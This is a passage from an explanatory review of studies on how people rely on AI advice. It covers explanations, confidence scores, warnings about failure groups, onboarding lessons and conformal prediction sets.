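The user never accepts advice blindly in the easy maze, so an explanation can't reduce overreliance there. In the hard maze, the user accepts advice blindly unless the explanation is easy to check. Written directions don't help because checking them takes almost as much effort as solving the maze.

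Vasconcelos and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with mazes. A simulated AI picked one of four exits and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and this route crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes, but in the largest ones it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Written directions such as "left, up, right" led to more overreliance than the highlighted route and were no better than no explanation.

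The researchers then made the AI's mistakes even easier to see by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero among the 15 people who saw this version. In another experiment, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. The cost-benefit account predicts this, because a larger reward makes the same effort more worthwhile.

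A convincing explanation can discourage users from making a worthwhile check. In the hard maze, checking is better than accepting if it takes less than 0.30 in effort. If the explanation raises the user's estimate of p from 80 to 95 per cent while the AI's accuracy stays the same, that limit falls to 0.075. Checking the highlighted route, which takes 0.10 in effort, then no longer seems worthwhile.

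### What makes an explanation checkable

Mazes are unusually well suited to explanations because a route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Few explanations are this conclusive, and some are easy to read but reveal little about whether the advice is right.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation is useful when a person can use it to confirm or reject the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues focus on how much effort a check takes, while Fok and Weld's argument raises the question of whether the check can detect an error at all. For example, the explanation that a used car has "low mileage for its age" may be true and easy to confirm, but the price may still be too high.

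An explanation's accuracy can also mislead people into accepting wrong advice. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays with an AI whose advice and explanations could both be wrong. Explanations improved performance when they and the advice were both right or both wrong. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was correct, participants tended to agree with the AI. Performance also suffered when the advice was right but the explanation contained many errors. Checking the explanation is therefore a good way to judge the advice only if the two tend to be wrong in the same cases.

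Explanations may not help people judge advice even when they reveal a flaw in the model. Michigan Engineering describes a study in which biased AI models reduced clinicians' performance. Explanations highlighted the irrelevant information the models were using, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the clinicians' performance did not recover. The clinicians still had to recognise that the information was irrelevant and know what to do instead.

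### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in a task where people could check the advice directly. In the study, 208 people assessed eight claims with an AI that was wrong about half of them. Participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read why the AI was more or less certain. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

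| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

People in all three groups told good advice from bad fairly well, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance. People checked less when they had explanations. The two groups with explanations opened all the documents 55 and 57 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent in the group without. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without making people noticeably better or worse at judging the verdicts.

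These results fit the argument that people need something they can verify. In early trials of the task, people who were asked whether each claim was true or false often read the evidence and ignored the AI. But everyone in the main experiment had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence improved their decisions. Choosing "do more research" also had no downside for participants, whereas people at work may not have time for it.

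### The same aid on two tasks

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite results on visual puzzles and verbal logic. In the first study, 27 people tried to find the missing panel in visual patterns. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they read or viewed the explanation, even though the explanation did not make them more accurate.

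In a second study, 100 people in five groups worked on the same kind of puzzle. Explanations from a language model again did not clearly help more than the AI's answer alone.

The third study used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. Four groups of 20 people saw its answer, either alone or with one additional aid.

| Aid | Agreed with right advice | Found the right answer despite wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
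|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations accepted more correct advice and recovered from more wrong advice. Persuasion alone cannot produce both changes. They were also the only group to be more accurate than the AI, which was right 60 per cent of the time.

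Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a written question. A reader can compare each step of the argument with the text, but for a visual puzzle they must first translate the words into shapes and positions. This suggestion agrees with the cost-benefit account, but it does not explain why the experts' written explanations helped so much less. The studies also used different AI models, so the type of task may not be the only reason their results differ.

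The evidence that people caught more errors comes from four questions, each answered by 20 people per group. People caught the error in 38 of 80 cases with the language model's explanations and in 22 of 80 without an aid. The paper reports identical test statistics for this recovery rate and for overall accuracy, which may be a copying error. The result is the best sign so far that fluent explanations can help people tell good advice from bad on a realistic task, but it needs repeating with more questions.

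### Sources and contradictions as cues

A list of sources lets people check an answer, but few may do so. Warren and colleagues describe a question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which people relied less on wrong answers when a language model listed its sources. Participants clicked on one or more of the sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the sources, which the researchers had vetted, may have mattered more than their content. If so, citing a respected source could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

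Making evidence easier to open seems to increase checking. In the fact-checking study, the documents were one click away in the same window, and 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim. Only three people never opened any. But the task was to assess claims, and participants had little else to do, so users of a search engine may check less.

People who open the evidence may still judge it poorly. The researchers removed the sources' names, and some participants looked for other signs of credibility. They tended to trust documents that contained statistics, although they could not tell where the numbers came from.

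A contradiction within an explanation can be an easier cue to use because readers can notice it without an outside source. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, earlier research found that inconsistencies within a single explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. One of Warren and colleagues' participants described doing this: "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." However, this cue doesn't help when a wrong answer has a coherent explanation.

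Disagreement between separate outputs is less clearly useful. In the Nobel laureate experiment, conflicting passages made people more cautious about both right and wrong advice. In the used-car experiment, some participants saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, as well as the overall verdict. The researchers arranged the cases so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the other two agreed.

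| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed: accepted right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agreed: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagreed: accepted right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagreed: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing two verdicts agree made people more likely to follow the AI, although agreement did not indicate how accurate it was. Seeing them disagree had almost no effect. People may have treated the photographs and specifications as independent evidence, but the same model produced both verdicts and could make the same mistake in each.

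This design cannot show how people would respond if disagreement did predict errors. Participants also received no feedback that could teach them what disagreement meant. A designer would need to find out whether disagreement predicts errors in their system, and then tell users.

### First answers and forced pauses

Some designs try to make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied *cognitive forcing* techniques, such as making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's or wait for its explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that these techniques reduced overreliance but also made people accept less of the correct advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a designer who relied on satisfaction ratings might remove the most effective designs.

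In the cost-benefit account, people who must answer before seeing the advice have already put in the effort of solving the task, so accepting the advice blindly no longer saves them that effort. They also have their own answer to compare with the AI's. But the advice no longer saves them time, and saving time may be the reason they use it. On a task as hard as the largest mazes, a hurried first answer may also be little better than a guess.

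The evidence is mixed on whether answering before seeing the AI's advice helps people avoid relying on wrong advice. Xu and colleagues found that both physicians and laypeople did worse when the AI was wrong if they saw its suggestion before answering. Spillner and colleagues found more overreliance among people who had answered first. The two studies used very different tasks and participants, and neither establishes a general rule.

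Answering before seeing the advice also gives people limited protection against a persuasive explanation. All the medical students in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues recorded their beliefs first, yet explanations still led many of them away from a right answer. People's confidence in their first answer may matter more. In the first puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, people with the lowest confidence switched to a conflicting AI answer 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 35.9 per cent for those with the highest confidence. Keeping a confident answer improves decisions only if confident answers are more often right.

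Making people wait before they answer gives them time to check the advice, but it doesn't otherwise help them check it. In the used-car experiment, participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, and they still accepted about 60 per cent of the wrong advice. Every participant had this delay, so they might have accepted even more without it. Matschak and colleagues suggest asking users to justify a change of mind before the system records it, which would require them to examine the explanation as well as wait, but they have not tested this.

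## Can people be told when an AI is likely to fail?

A designer can tell people how likely the system's advice is to be right, either in the current case or in a certain kind of case, instead of explaining a piece of advice. The navigation app might display "70 per cent sure" or "often misses football matches", and the driver can use either message without knowing why the app makes mistakes.

### Confidence scores on each case

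If a confidence score is calibrated, the user can use it as p in the break-even rule. The three AIs in the table give the same advice in ten cases and are right in six, but they report different confidence.

| Case | Advice | AI with varied scores | AI with flat scores | AI with inflated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | Right | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | Right | 80% | 60% | 95% |
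| 4 | Right | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| 5 | Wrong | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| 6 | Right | 40% | 60% | 95% |
| 7 | Right | 40% | 60% | 95% |
| 8 | Wrong | 40% | 60% | 95% |
| 9 | Wrong | 40% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | Wrong | 40% | 60% | 95% |

The varied scores are calibrated, because the advice is right in four of the five cases marked 80 per cent and two of the five marked 40 per cent. The flat scores are calibrated too, but they don't help the user tell one case from another. The inflated scores are not calibrated.

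Suppose a user gains 1 point for accepting right advice, loses 1 for accepting wrong advice and gets nothing for deciding alone. Accepting advice then gains points on average when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. A user who relies on the varied scores accepts the first five pieces of advice and earns 3 points, while one who relies on the flat or inflated scores accepts all ten and earns 2.

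Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people use such scores well. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to use a model's instead. Half the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

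Without seeing the model's confidence, participants chose its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. When they could see it, they chose the model more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, even if they had to choose before seeing its prediction. Their reliance followed the model's reliability more closely, but their decisions became no more accurate.

The break-even rule helps to explain why. Participants working alone were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the model, and were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence. On average, they would have done best to accept all its advice, even when the score was low. When the score was high, they had usually reached the same answer themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores would help more where people have information the model lacks. They gave some participants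 one such fact, the marital status of the person being assessed, but it made no clear difference.

The way an interface states confidence may also matter. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked laypeople to screen 15 skin images for cancer with an AI that was right on 12 of them. Correcting the AI's probabilities to match its accuracy more closely did not significantly change how people relied on it. Stating the corrected figures as frequencies, such as nine cases in ten, helped people adjust their reliance. No group saw the uncorrected figures as frequencies, so the wording alone may account for the benefit.

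### When the scores mislead

People also act on confidence scores that poorly predict whether the AI is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice that a simulated AI gave with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

The researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated on the eight puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated on the seven where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

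The table compares how often participants responded badly to the advice with how often they responded well. A figure above 1 means the bad response was more common.

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| First right, AI wrong: gave up the right answer | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| First wrong, AI right: rejected the right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Participants who already had the right answer usually kept it, even when the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence. But when they had the wrong answer and the AI gave the right one with low confidence, they usually rejected it.

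Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the AI's confidence did not fit its advice. A simpler explanation is that they followed the confidence label. The figures for all high-confidence advice (0.46 and 0.53) and all low-confidence advice (0.14 and 5.96) almost exactly match those in the table. Someone who accepts confident advice and ignores the rest does well whenever the label is right. Here it was right on only 8 of the 15 puzzles labelled high or low confidence.

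The 18-point difference is between cases where the label pointed the right way and cases where it did not, rather than between a calibrated AI and a miscalibrated one. Even a well-calibrated system will produce some of both. By the experiment's definition, cases 5, 6 and 7 in the ten-case table would be miscalibrated for the AI with varied scores, even though those scores match its success rate exactly. Participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may have contributed. Li and Steyvers found that people can learn from feedback to correct for an overconfident AI, but they can learn little from labels this unreliable.

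### Highlighting uncertain words

A language model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word as it writes, so an interface can highlight the less likely ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared this highlighting with two other aids. Its 400 participants answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o.

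One group saw plain advice and another saw the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it. For a third group, words with a probability below about 61 per cent appeared in pink and those below about 37 per cent in red. The fourth group saw the advice without its conclusion and had to work it out from the argument. The table gives the results for the LSAT questions.

| Advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Sum |
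|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| With a reminder | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Without its conclusion | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.21 |

Highlighting helped people resist wrong advice, but they also followed less of the right advice, though that drop was small enough to be chance. As a result, they were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong. In the jar task, highlighting did not improve reliance either, and people fully adopted helpful estimates 30 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent with plain advice. They also rated the AI as less accurate and less helpful, and said it gave them less confidence.

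Word probabilities may be the wrong thing to highlight. A model can assign a low probability to a word in a true statement because another wording was also likely, or a high probability to every word of a false one. Participants knew that the colours marked uncertainty, but not how the researchers had measured it.

The reminder was the only aid that clearly improved the ratio of right to wrong reliance, and it did so only on the LSAT questions. Every answer carried the same reminder, so it didn't show which answers were wrong. It may have prompted people to check, but the improvement may also be due to chance, since it was one of twelve comparisons of this ratio and had a p-value of 0.04.

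### Warnings about groups of cases

A designer can also tell users which kinds of case an AI often gets wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* tested such warnings with 225 people, who identified birds, satellite images or fake hotel reviews. Each person judged 30 cases. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five cases of one kind and one of five cases of another. For the hotel reviews, the two kinds the AI often got wrong were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

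Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and some also saw a warning on each case from a group where the AI was weak. On the reviews and the birds, people who saw warnings did better than people working alone. They did no better on the satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between people who saw the warnings and people who saw only the AI's answers.

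The warnings helped directly with two species of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, but people who also saw the warnings did not.

On the reviews, by contrast, the warnings did not improve accuracy on the cases they covered. People did better on the other cases, where they relied more on the AI. They may not have known how to use the warnings. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20 per cent of the time, the opposite verdict is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's verdict on both weak groups and accepted the rest could expect 26 right answers out of 30 (19 + 3 + 4). Accepting every verdict would give 22 right answers, and even participants with warnings averaged fewer than 22.

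A useful warning, such as "confuses these two woodpeckers", therefore shows people how to correct the AI. The paper also recommends keeping warnings simple, partly because of the Marvin finding on parsimony. It recommends using few of them because people start to ignore constant alerts.

People also relied on the AI more in cases without a warning. This helped here because the AI was right in 95 per cent of them, but it could do harm if those cases included failures the developers had not found.

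### Finding failure groups and teaching them

In that experiment, the researchers chose the weak groups and the interface marked each case that belonged to one. For a real system, someone has to find the groups. If users learn about them in advance, they also have to remember them and recognise which new cases belong to them.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search. They recorded people's answers without the AI, the AI's answers and when people chose to use them. They then turned each case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together, and searched for clusters where people would gain most from changing their habits:

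gain = errors with people's usual choice − errors with the recommended choice.

Suppose people usually ignore the AI on a group of 50 road images and get 30 right, while the AI gets 42 right. Following the rule "use the AI" would then lead to 12 fewer errors. The search therefore finds cases where people misjudge whether to rely on the AI, which may include cases where the AI does well. It avoids groups that are too small, too large or too mixed for one rule.

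A language model then describes each group from 15 examples inside it and 5 outside. The algorithm finds the case outside the group that best fits the description and the case inside the group that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to account for them. In one example, the first description mentioned highways at night but not that they were empty. After a counterexample of a busy city street, a later version specified uncongested highways.

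Each lesson covers one group. The participant judges one example and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then see a description of the group, more examples, advice on whether to use the AI, and how accurate people and the AI are on that group. Participants repeat any lesson they got wrong. In an earlier study, the team had asked people to write their own descriptions of the groups, and only half did so accurately.

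Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark with help from GPT-3.5. During the task, some people saw a recommendation on whether to use the AI, either in addition to the lessons or instead of them.

| | Traffic lights | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
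| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on the traffic-light task and had no clear effect on the MMLU questions. Recommendations without lessons may have lowered accuracy on the MMLU questions, but that difference could be due to chance. On the traffic-light task, accuracy was 82.6 per cent with the full lessons and 80.4 per cent with simpler lessons that used groups from another algorithm and left out the descriptions. These results are too close to show how much the descriptions added to practice with feedback.

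The results of the two tasks may differ because the AI's advantage over people differed. People and the AI were about equally good at spotting traffic lights, so people could gain by knowing when to use their own answer. On the MMLU questions, the AI was 20 points better. If it is right on only 35 per cent of a group of questions but a person would be right on 30 per cent, the person should still accept its advice, even after learning that it often fails on those questions. GPT-3.5 also often responded that it could not answer, which warned people even without a lesson.

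### Why lessons can fail

Showing people that an AI makes mistakes may make them rely on it less in general. After the practice session tested by He and colleagues, people rejected more good advice, and their accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent. No one had told them which kinds of review the AI got wrong. The researchers suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early led people to rely on it too little. However, the changes did not differ reliably from those in the control group. Sessions averaged about 51 minutes, so fatigue may have contributed.

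*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* investigated why the MMLU lessons had not helped. One possibility was that GPT-3.5's errors did not form groups worth teaching. The paper used two measures to check:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / right answers in the group.

If a model makes 200 errors on a set of questions, a group of 90 questions with 30 of those errors has a coverage of 15 per cent and an error ratio of 0.5, the paper's threshold for a group worth teaching people about. Every mathematics subject met the threshold, as did two health subjects that accounted for 37 per cent of the errors on health questions.

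Poor descriptions were another possible cause. A language model rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well descriptions from several methods matched the known groups. Those from the algorithm by Mozannar and colleagues averaged 3.25 at best, and descriptions rated 3 often left out something important. Asking a language model what the wrongly answered questions had in common usually produced better descriptions.

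The original study may also have used the wrong measure, team accuracy, which doesn't improve if people recognise that the AI will probably fail but can't answer the question themselves. In the new study, 20 people instead said whether they would use the AI on each of 20 questions, before and after being taught the descriptions from the original study. Eighteen of them became better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average effect was large (0.88 standard deviations).

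The descriptions were the same, so their quality can't fully explain why the original lessons failed. But the new study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions twice. The participants were doctoral students and their friends, recruited after a pilot with online workers produced mostly unreliable answers. The study did not test whether their final answers improved.

### Which failures can be described, and for how long?

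The lessons in that study worked much better for some subjects than others. People's accuracy in predicting failures rose from 13 to 87 per cent on global facts and from 60 to 92 per cent on elementary mathematics. It fell from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent on machine learning. People seem to have matched questions in these last two subjects to descriptions that did not clearly apply. Even an accurate description helps only if users can recognise which cases it covers.

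Many errors fall outside any group worth teaching users to recognise. On a set of school mathematics problems, five groups met the threshold for GPT-3.5 and covered 38 per cent of its errors. For GPT-4o, only one group met it and covered 11 per cent, so a user who learned to recognise that group perfectly would still have no warning of the other 89 per cent.

Fixing a known AI failure can create others, and the training data needed may be expensive or hard to find. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* presents describing the failure as a way to help users while developers work on a fix.

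A description also goes out of date when the system changes. A lesson on GPT-3.5's five groups would be a poor guide to GPT-4o. After an update fixes the errors in one group, users who follow the old warning will reject correct advice. The same paper suggests repeating the analysis and updating the descriptions for each new version. That could spare users some of the slow relearning that follows an update, but developers would have to test each version on enough cases of each kind to find its new weaknesses.

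## Does a fixed set of options remove the need to judge the AI?

With the aids described so far, the user decides whether to accept the advice or override it. A binding option set removes that decision by requiring the user to choose an answer from a list.

In the systems that researchers have tested, the AI narrows the options to a new list for each case, and only the rule that the user must choose from the list is fixed. A navigation app of this kind might offer one route on a quiet morning and three on a match day, and the driver would have to take one of them. "A fixed set of options" could also mean a menu that is the same in every case, such as a form that always offers the same 16 categories. The user learns nothing about the case at hand from such a menu, and the evidence doesn't show whether it helps.

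Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed binding lists to help people who don't know when to trust an AI. The designer decides how often the list may leave out the right answer, and the user only has to judge which answer on the list is right for the case, without having to judge the AI.

### How conformal prediction builds the list

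*Conformal prediction* turns the output of an existing classifier into lists that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the common version, which works even if the classifier's own probabilities are unreliable. For example, the designer of a classifier that identifies animals in photographs might want lists that miss the right answer no more than 10 per cent of the time.

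1. The designer collects *calibration cases*, photographs with known answers that played no part in training the classifier. Here there are 19.
2. Each case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. If the classifier gave the right animal a probability of 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
3. The designer sorts the scores and picks a cutoff. Its position is (number of cases + 1) × (1 − miss rate), rounded up. This is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cutoff is the 18th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85.
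4. For a new photograph, the system scores every possible label in the same way and keeps those at or below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.85, a label needs a probability of at least 0.15 to stay.

| Label | Probability | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Cat | 0.12 | 0.88 | No |
| Wolf | 0.08 | 0.92 | No |

To see why this works, we can rank the score of the new photograph's right label together with the 19 calibration scores. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, ignoring ties. The right label stays on the list if its score is among the 18 smallest, which happens 18 times in 20, or 90 per cent of the time. This holds even if the classifier is poor, because the low probabilities it gives to right answers raise the cutoff and make the lists longer.

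The argument requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. It also gives only an average, so an unlucky sample of calibration cases can lead to more errors. A formula in the paper by Straitouri and colleagues implies that about 8 per cent of samples of 19 calibration cases would produce lists that miss the right answer more than 20 per cent of the time. Using more calibration cases makes this less likely.

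The average can also hide differences between types of case. If a fifth of the photographs show rare animals, the lists could contain the right answer for 95 per cent of photographs of common animals and 70 per cent of those of rare ones, and the overall rate would still be 90 per cent. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe the guarantee as "personalized".

The lists vary in length, and a long one means the classifier is unsure. This variation seems useful. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee.

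A plain list omits some of what the classifier computed, so a user who sees "fox, dog" does not know that fox was more likely. Hullman and colleagues argue that there is therefore no single best way to use a list. Some people form their own answer and check whether it is on the list, while others read the list first to narrow their search. A cautious user can pick the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. For example, a doctor whose list contains eczema and melanoma might refer the patient to a specialist, because missing a melanoma would be worse than an unnecessary appointment.

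### Choosing the miss rate

With a binding list, the user's accuracy is

share of lists that contain the right answer × share of those lists from which the user picks it.

A lower miss rate increases the first share but makes the lists longer, which usually reduces the second. The figures below are invented.

| Miss rate | Lists with the right answer | User picks it from those lists | Final accuracy |
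|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 80% | 79.2% |
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 94% | 84.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% | 78.4% |

The best of these miss rates is 5 per cent. At 1 per cent, choosing from the lists is too hard, and at 20 per cent, the lists omit the right answer too often.

If the list is optional, users can get some cases right by answering outside it, but they can also reject a list that contains the right answer. Their accuracy then depends on knowing when the list is wrong, which many people find difficult. If users must choose from the list, their accuracy no longer depends on that judgement. They are always wrong when the right answer is missing, and the designer has decided how often that happens.

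To find the best miss rate, the designer has to know how well people choose from lists of different lengths. Straitouri and colleagues estimated this with a mathematical model of users and tested their system only in simulations. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) replaced the model with answers from real people. Testing every possible cutoff separately would take many answers, so they assumed *monotonicity*, meaning that if the right answer is on the list, removing wrong options never makes the task harder.

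Suppose the animal is a dog, and a user picks "dog" from a list of fox, dog and cat. Under monotonicity, they would also have picked it from fox and dog. They would certainly have failed with a list containing only fox. One answer therefore gives the results for two shorter lists, but not for a longer list that adds wolf. If the user had wrongly picked "cat", monotonicity would imply that they would also have failed with the longer list. The method starts in the middle of the range and repeatedly halves what remains, so it can get a result for each of 120 cutoffs from about seven answers.

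The assumption has a weaker and a stronger version. *Interventional monotonicity* means that people are at least as accurate on average with the shorter list, which an experiment can test. *Counterfactual monotonicity* means that the same person facing the same case would do at least as well with the shorter list. No experiment can test this, because a person can't see the same case for the first time with both lists. It could fail, for example, if seeing "wolf" on the longer list prompted a user to look more closely at the animal's ears.

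### Binding and optional lists compared

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people online, who made 194,407 predictions about 1,200 photographs from an existing dataset. Each photograph showed one of 16 things, such as a chair, a boat or a bear. The dataset's creators had added visual noise to make the objects harder to recognise. People working alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8 per cent of the time. The researchers used 120 photographs for calibration and collected answers for every list the method could produce for each photograph.

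In the binding version, participants could choose only from the list, while the optional version added an "Other" button that let them pick any of the remaining labels. Binding lists led to higher accuracy than optional ones at all miss rates that gave competitive results. At very high miss rates, accuracy in the two versions became similar because the method produced many empty lists, and the researchers let participants in both versions choose from all 16 labels when a list was empty.

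The experiment also supported interventional monotonicity. When the right answer was on the list, people did better with shorter lists, except on photographs so easy that people nearly always got them right. The cutoffs found from people's real answers led to higher accuracy than the cutoff chosen with the earlier model of users.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) use the earlier study's appendix to explain why an extra option made people less accurate. With optional lists, people sometimes found the right answer when the list lacked it, but they more often gave a wrong answer when the list contained the right one.

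That comparison does not fully explain the result, because people with binding lists also pick wrong answers from lists that contain the right one. Suppose 90 of 100 lists contain the right answer. The table shows one group with binding lists and two possible groups with optional lists.

| | Binding | Optional, group A | Optional, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the list has the answer (of 90) | 81 | 76 | 79 |
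| Right when the list lacks it (of 10) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Final answers right (of 100) | 81 | 79 | 82 |

People do better with optional lists than with binding ones when rescues outnumber the extra mistakes they make by leaving good lists. Both optional groups have three rescues, but group A makes five extra mistakes and group B makes two, so only group B does better than people with binding lists. Total mistakes on good lists (14 in group A and 11 in group B) far outnumber rescues in both groups, so they don't show which kind of list works better. Binding lists did better in the actual experiment, so the extra mistakes there must have outnumbered the rescues, as in group A.

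The result depends on who the users are. Participants were online workers recognising everyday objects, and they had no information that the classifier lacked. A specialist who can tell when the list omits the right answer would correct more of these errors and might do better with an optional list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that their study covered only one task and included no experts.

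### Narrowing a series of actions

Unlike identifying an object, many tasks require a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested binding lists in a wildfire-fighting game. The player sees a forest of 100 tiles, some of them burning. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one tile, and then the remaining fires may spread to neighbouring tiles. The aim is to have as many healthy tiles as possible when the fire ends.

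An AI agent trained on the game rates every burning tile, and the researchers rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The player may choose the best-rated tile or any other rated close enough to it. If the permitted gap is 0.10 and four tiles have ratings of 1.00, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.40, the player can choose either of the first two. A gap of 0 leaves almost no choice, while a gap of 1 leaves every burning tile available. The system also adds a small random boost to every rating except the best, so the mix of lists of permitted tiles changes gradually as the gap changes. This makes it easier to search for the best gap.

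This system does not use conformal prediction, and it can't guarantee a miss rate because the game has no single right move to include. Designers have to find a good gap by observing how well people play.

The 1,600 participants played ten games each, with different gaps. At the best gap, they earned an average reward 29.65 per cent higher than people playing without help and 2.31 per cent higher than the AI agent. The reward is negative and counts the tiles that catch fire, so they lost roughly 30 per cent fewer tiles than people playing without help. The differences were statistically significant (p = 0.01).

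People and the AI together therefore did better than either alone, which researchers call *complementarity*. According to the paper, binding lists had already achieved this in classification tasks. But the AI agent alone played much better than unaided people, so most of the improvement came from steering people towards its preferred moves. The best results came with gaps of around 0.10, which removed many of the player's options. Players' own choices added the remaining 2.31 per cent. That figure may be a little high, because the researchers tried dozens of gaps and reported the result for the best one. They also describe the task as a "toy" game, so the gain may be a different size in real emergencies.

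### When the list blocks a right answer

A binding list can force a person to answer wrongly when they would have answered correctly without it. If the list offers only fox and dog, a user who recognises a wolf in the photograph can't choose it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this *counterfactual harm*.

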